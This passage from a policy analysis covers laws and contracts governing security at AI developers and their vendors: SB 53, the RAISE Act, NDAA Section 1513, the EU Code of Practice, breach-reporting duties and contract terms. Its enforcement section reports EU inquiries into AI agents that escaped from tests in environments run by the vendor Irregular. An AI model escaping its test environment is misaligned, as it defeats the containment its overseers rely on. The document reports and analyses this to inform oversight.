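The law also sets no minimum level of security. A developer that breaks its own framework or makes misleading claims about it can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can seek that penalty. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum EU fine would be $600 million.

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new model, but giving the model to another company mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deployment. This exception is sensible, since a public report before every test would be impractical. It also means an unreleased model can pass through several labelling and testing firms before the developer has to publish anything about it.

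New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is also aimed at large developers. It requires them to report a safety incident within 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. Audits could reveal more about vendors than a developer's own framework does, provided the auditors test vendors' accounts and keys as well as reading the developer's policies.

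Section 1513 of the US National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025, applies to any company with a Department of Defense contract to develop, deploy, store or host AI that the department acquires (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). It protects source code, training methods and training data as well as weights, so it covers much of the inside knowledge that the state and EU rules leave out. A labelling firm that works only for the developer has no contract with the department, so the duties would apply to it only if the department's rules required contractors to pass them on to subcontractors through a flow-down clause.

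Section 1513 requires the department to create a security framework and write it into its procurement rules. The strictest requirements should give protection similar to that of national security systems. The department must also weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development. The section sets no penalty, but a contractor that broke the resulting terms could lose its contract, and could face a fraud suit if it had falsely claimed to comply.

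Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the framework is also meant to become part of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the department's programme for checking contractors' security. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* reports that on 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the programme's second phase, due to start on 10 November, so it could look for ways to reduce the burden on companies. This may well delay the AI requirements too.

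| Instrument | Weights | Interface access | Vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Covered as part of the model | Not named, but arguably covered | Not bound |
| EU Code of Practice | Named | Partly covered, through account controls and a general aim of preventing unauthorised access | Bound only through the developer |
| California's SB 53 | Named, if unreleased | Not named | Not bound |
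| US defence act, Section 1513 | Named | Not named | Bound, once rules exist, if they contract with the department |

### Enforcement so far

The European Commission has started to use its powers but has not fined any developer for poor security. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as 1 September.

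Mills says more than 30 companies received questions about safety, security and copyright. Mondaq separates the requests into two sets, and only the set about copyright and training data went to more than 30 companies. The other set, about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The number of companies that had to answer security questions is therefore unclear and may be much smaller than 30.

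In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests for information (dpa, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). Each request must state its purpose and a deadline, and a developer can be fined for a misleading or incomplete answer. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model.

The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many times their models had escaped from tests and which incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

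In July, however, Commission officials had said that both companies told them about their incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both statements can be true, because more incidents came to light after July. Virkkunen also said that developers sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. The developer may know even less when an outside firm runs the test, as Irregular did.

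On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* says the replies arrived on 24 November.

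The AI Act exempts some research, and these incidents happened during tests, so the companies could argue that the Act does not apply. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A case against Anthropic might also show how far a developer is responsible for a vendor's mistake, since Irregular ran the environments where the incidents with Anthropic's models occurred.

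Virkkunen told ECO that several US states are also investigating. Mills reports that senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September that would create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. If the bill passes, a four-day violation could cost up to $1 million, which is California's maximum for one violation.

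### Who must tell whom after a breach

Most duties to report a vendor's breach come from privacy law, which protects people's data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that processes personal data for a customer must tell that customer of a breach "without undue delay". The customer then has 72 hours to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. US states have their own rules, and Uber notified attorneys general under them after the Fireworks breach.

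An API key for a restricted model and the model's name are not normally personal data, so a vendor that loses only these may have no duty under privacy law to tell anyone. Even when personal data leaks, the vendor may not have to notify the AI developer. Mercor, for example, recruits experts for its own business, so it had to notify the experts, but that duty did not extend to the AI developers whose projects they worked on.

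| Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor processing personal data for a customer | The customer | Without undue delay (GDPR) | A personal data breach |
| The customer | Data protection regulator | 72 hours (GDPR) | The same breach, if it may put people at risk |
| Developer that signed the EU Code | AI Office | Five days | A serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including theft of weights |
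| Developer covered by SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | A "critical safety incident" |
| The same developer | A suitable public authority, such as the police | 24 hours | Such an incident, if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Vendor that loses a key or model access | The developer | Whatever the contract says | Whatever the contract says |

California's definition of a critical safety incident covers unauthorised access to model weights, or their theft, only if it results in death or bodily injury. Reports under this provision therefore come too late to serve as an early warning. If a thief copied the weights of a dangerous model and kept them for later use, the provision would not require the developer to report it. On the known facts, neither the LLaMA leak nor the unauthorised use of Mythos would have met the test.

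The Code's rule is better because theft of model weights is enough to require a report. The developer sends a first report, updates it at least every four weeks, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It is doubtful whether unauthorised use through a contractor's account would count as a serious breach if it caused little known harm, as in the Mythos case.

The five-day deadline starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, so a slow vendor can delay the report without making the developer late. Mixpanel took 16 days to give OpenAI the affected data. If a vendor took that long to tell a developer about stolen weights, the AI Office might not hear about the theft for three weeks.

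The Code asks developers to tell users and other outsiders how to report incidents, but this does not oblige vendors to report them. The Pentagon's standard contract clause on cyber incidents is a stronger example. It requires contractors to report to the department within 72 hours, and requires the relevant subcontractors to report to it directly.

### How contracts divide the loss

AI developers rarely publish their vendor contracts, but the European Commission's 2021 template for companies that process personal data is a useful published example. Its terms deal with most of the same problems, though they would need changes to cover keys, weights and model access.

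**Audit rights** let the customer check the vendor's security. The template allows inspections of the vendor's premises and lets the customer take existing certificates into account. For an AI developer, the right should also cover access records and any test environment's settings. A clause granting only a SOC 2 report would not have given Irregular's customers a way to find the open connection.

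**Time limits for notice** are weak in the template, which repeats the GDPR's "without undue delay". A number of hours is easier to enforce. Vendors prefer the limit to start when they confirm a breach, because early warnings can be wrong and alarm customers. But a developer can easily replace a key on suspicion alone, so it should ask for the limit to start as soon as the vendor suspects that someone has misused a credential.

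**Flow-down terms** in the template require the vendor to give its subcontractors the same duties in substance, and the vendor stays fully responsible to the customer if a subcontractor fails to meet them. The customer has no contract with the subcontractor, so the template lets it act directly, but only if the vendor disappears or becomes insolvent. The customer can then end the subcontract and order the subcontractor to return or erase the data. A developer could ask for similar direct rights that apply after a breach.

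Software and cloud contracts commonly **cap damages** at the fees paid over the previous 12 months, sometimes with a higher cap for data breaches. If a testing firm earns $2 million a year from a developer and causes a leak that costs the developer $200 million, a 12-month cap limits the developer's recovery to 1% of its loss. Many contracts also exclude lost profits, which may be most of the damage when a rival obtains a model.

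Vendors have good reasons to insist on liability caps. A small testing firm could not pay $200 million anyway, and few would take the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. A developer could accept the cap but require the vendor to carry insurance, and the insurer might then demand better security. The developer would still have to prove that the vendor caused the loss, which would be hard in the Mythos case because it is uncertain how the group learned Anthropic's naming format.

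**The right to cut access** is probably the most valuable term, because it limits the damage rather than compensating for it afterward. Contracts often give a party that breaks the terms some weeks to fix the problem before the other side may end the agreement, so a developer should have a separate right to suspend a vendor's credentials immediately, on suspicion alone, without owing compensation for the interruption. Vendors can reasonably ask for a prompt review, since a suspended labelling firm still has to pay its workers.

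### Binding rules or contracts

The strongest argument for binding vendors by law is that contracts protect only the companies that sign them. If thieves used a restricted model to attack a hospital, the hospital would have no contract with the developer or its vendor. Both companies would therefore tend to spend less on security than the possible harm justifies. This matters less for models whose leak would mainly reduce the developer's commercial lead, because the developer already has a strong reason to choose careful vendors and write strict terms.

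Another reason for binding rules is that some developers lack the bargaining power to get the security terms they want. A large developer can dictate terms to a small labelling firm but not to a cloud company it depends on, and a start-up may have to accept whatever its host offers. Suppliers may also agree to terms and then not follow them. The law firm Freshfields notes that some defence contractors accepted security terms without investing the time and resources to understand and follow them. Those terms came from government requirements, which shows that binding rules can have much the same weakness as contracts if nobody checks compliance.

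The main argument for relying on contracts is that vendors differ widely. A developer knows which vendors hold model weights, which have narrow accounts and which only measure website visits. A single legal standard would probably be too strict for web analytics vendors or too weak for those hosting weights. Compliance costs could also drive out small testing firms. The US government currently favours light regulation. An executive order of 2 June 2026 rejected a licensing regime for AI development, according to the Washington Examiner.

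Regulators would struggle to supervise vendors directly. The chairs who drafted the Code's security chapter expected only 5 to 15 developers to fall under the EU's systemic-risk duties, and still thought the AI Office's safety unit should grow to 100 people. If ten developers each had 40 vendors, with no overlap, the unit would have 400 more companies to watch. It is more practical to hold developers responsible for their vendors' security and let them decide how to achieve it.

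Developers can't act on breaches they don't know about, so a law could require any company that loses credentials, weights or confidential details of a restricted model to warn the developer within a day or two, whatever its contract says. This would be a small burden on careful vendors and would not dictate how they run their systems. It would also help a developer whose plans or keys leaked through a supplier's supplier, provided the company that lost them could tell whose they were. A simpler step would be to amend the state laws to cover unauthorised use through an interface and to require developers to report stolen weights even if no one has been hurt.
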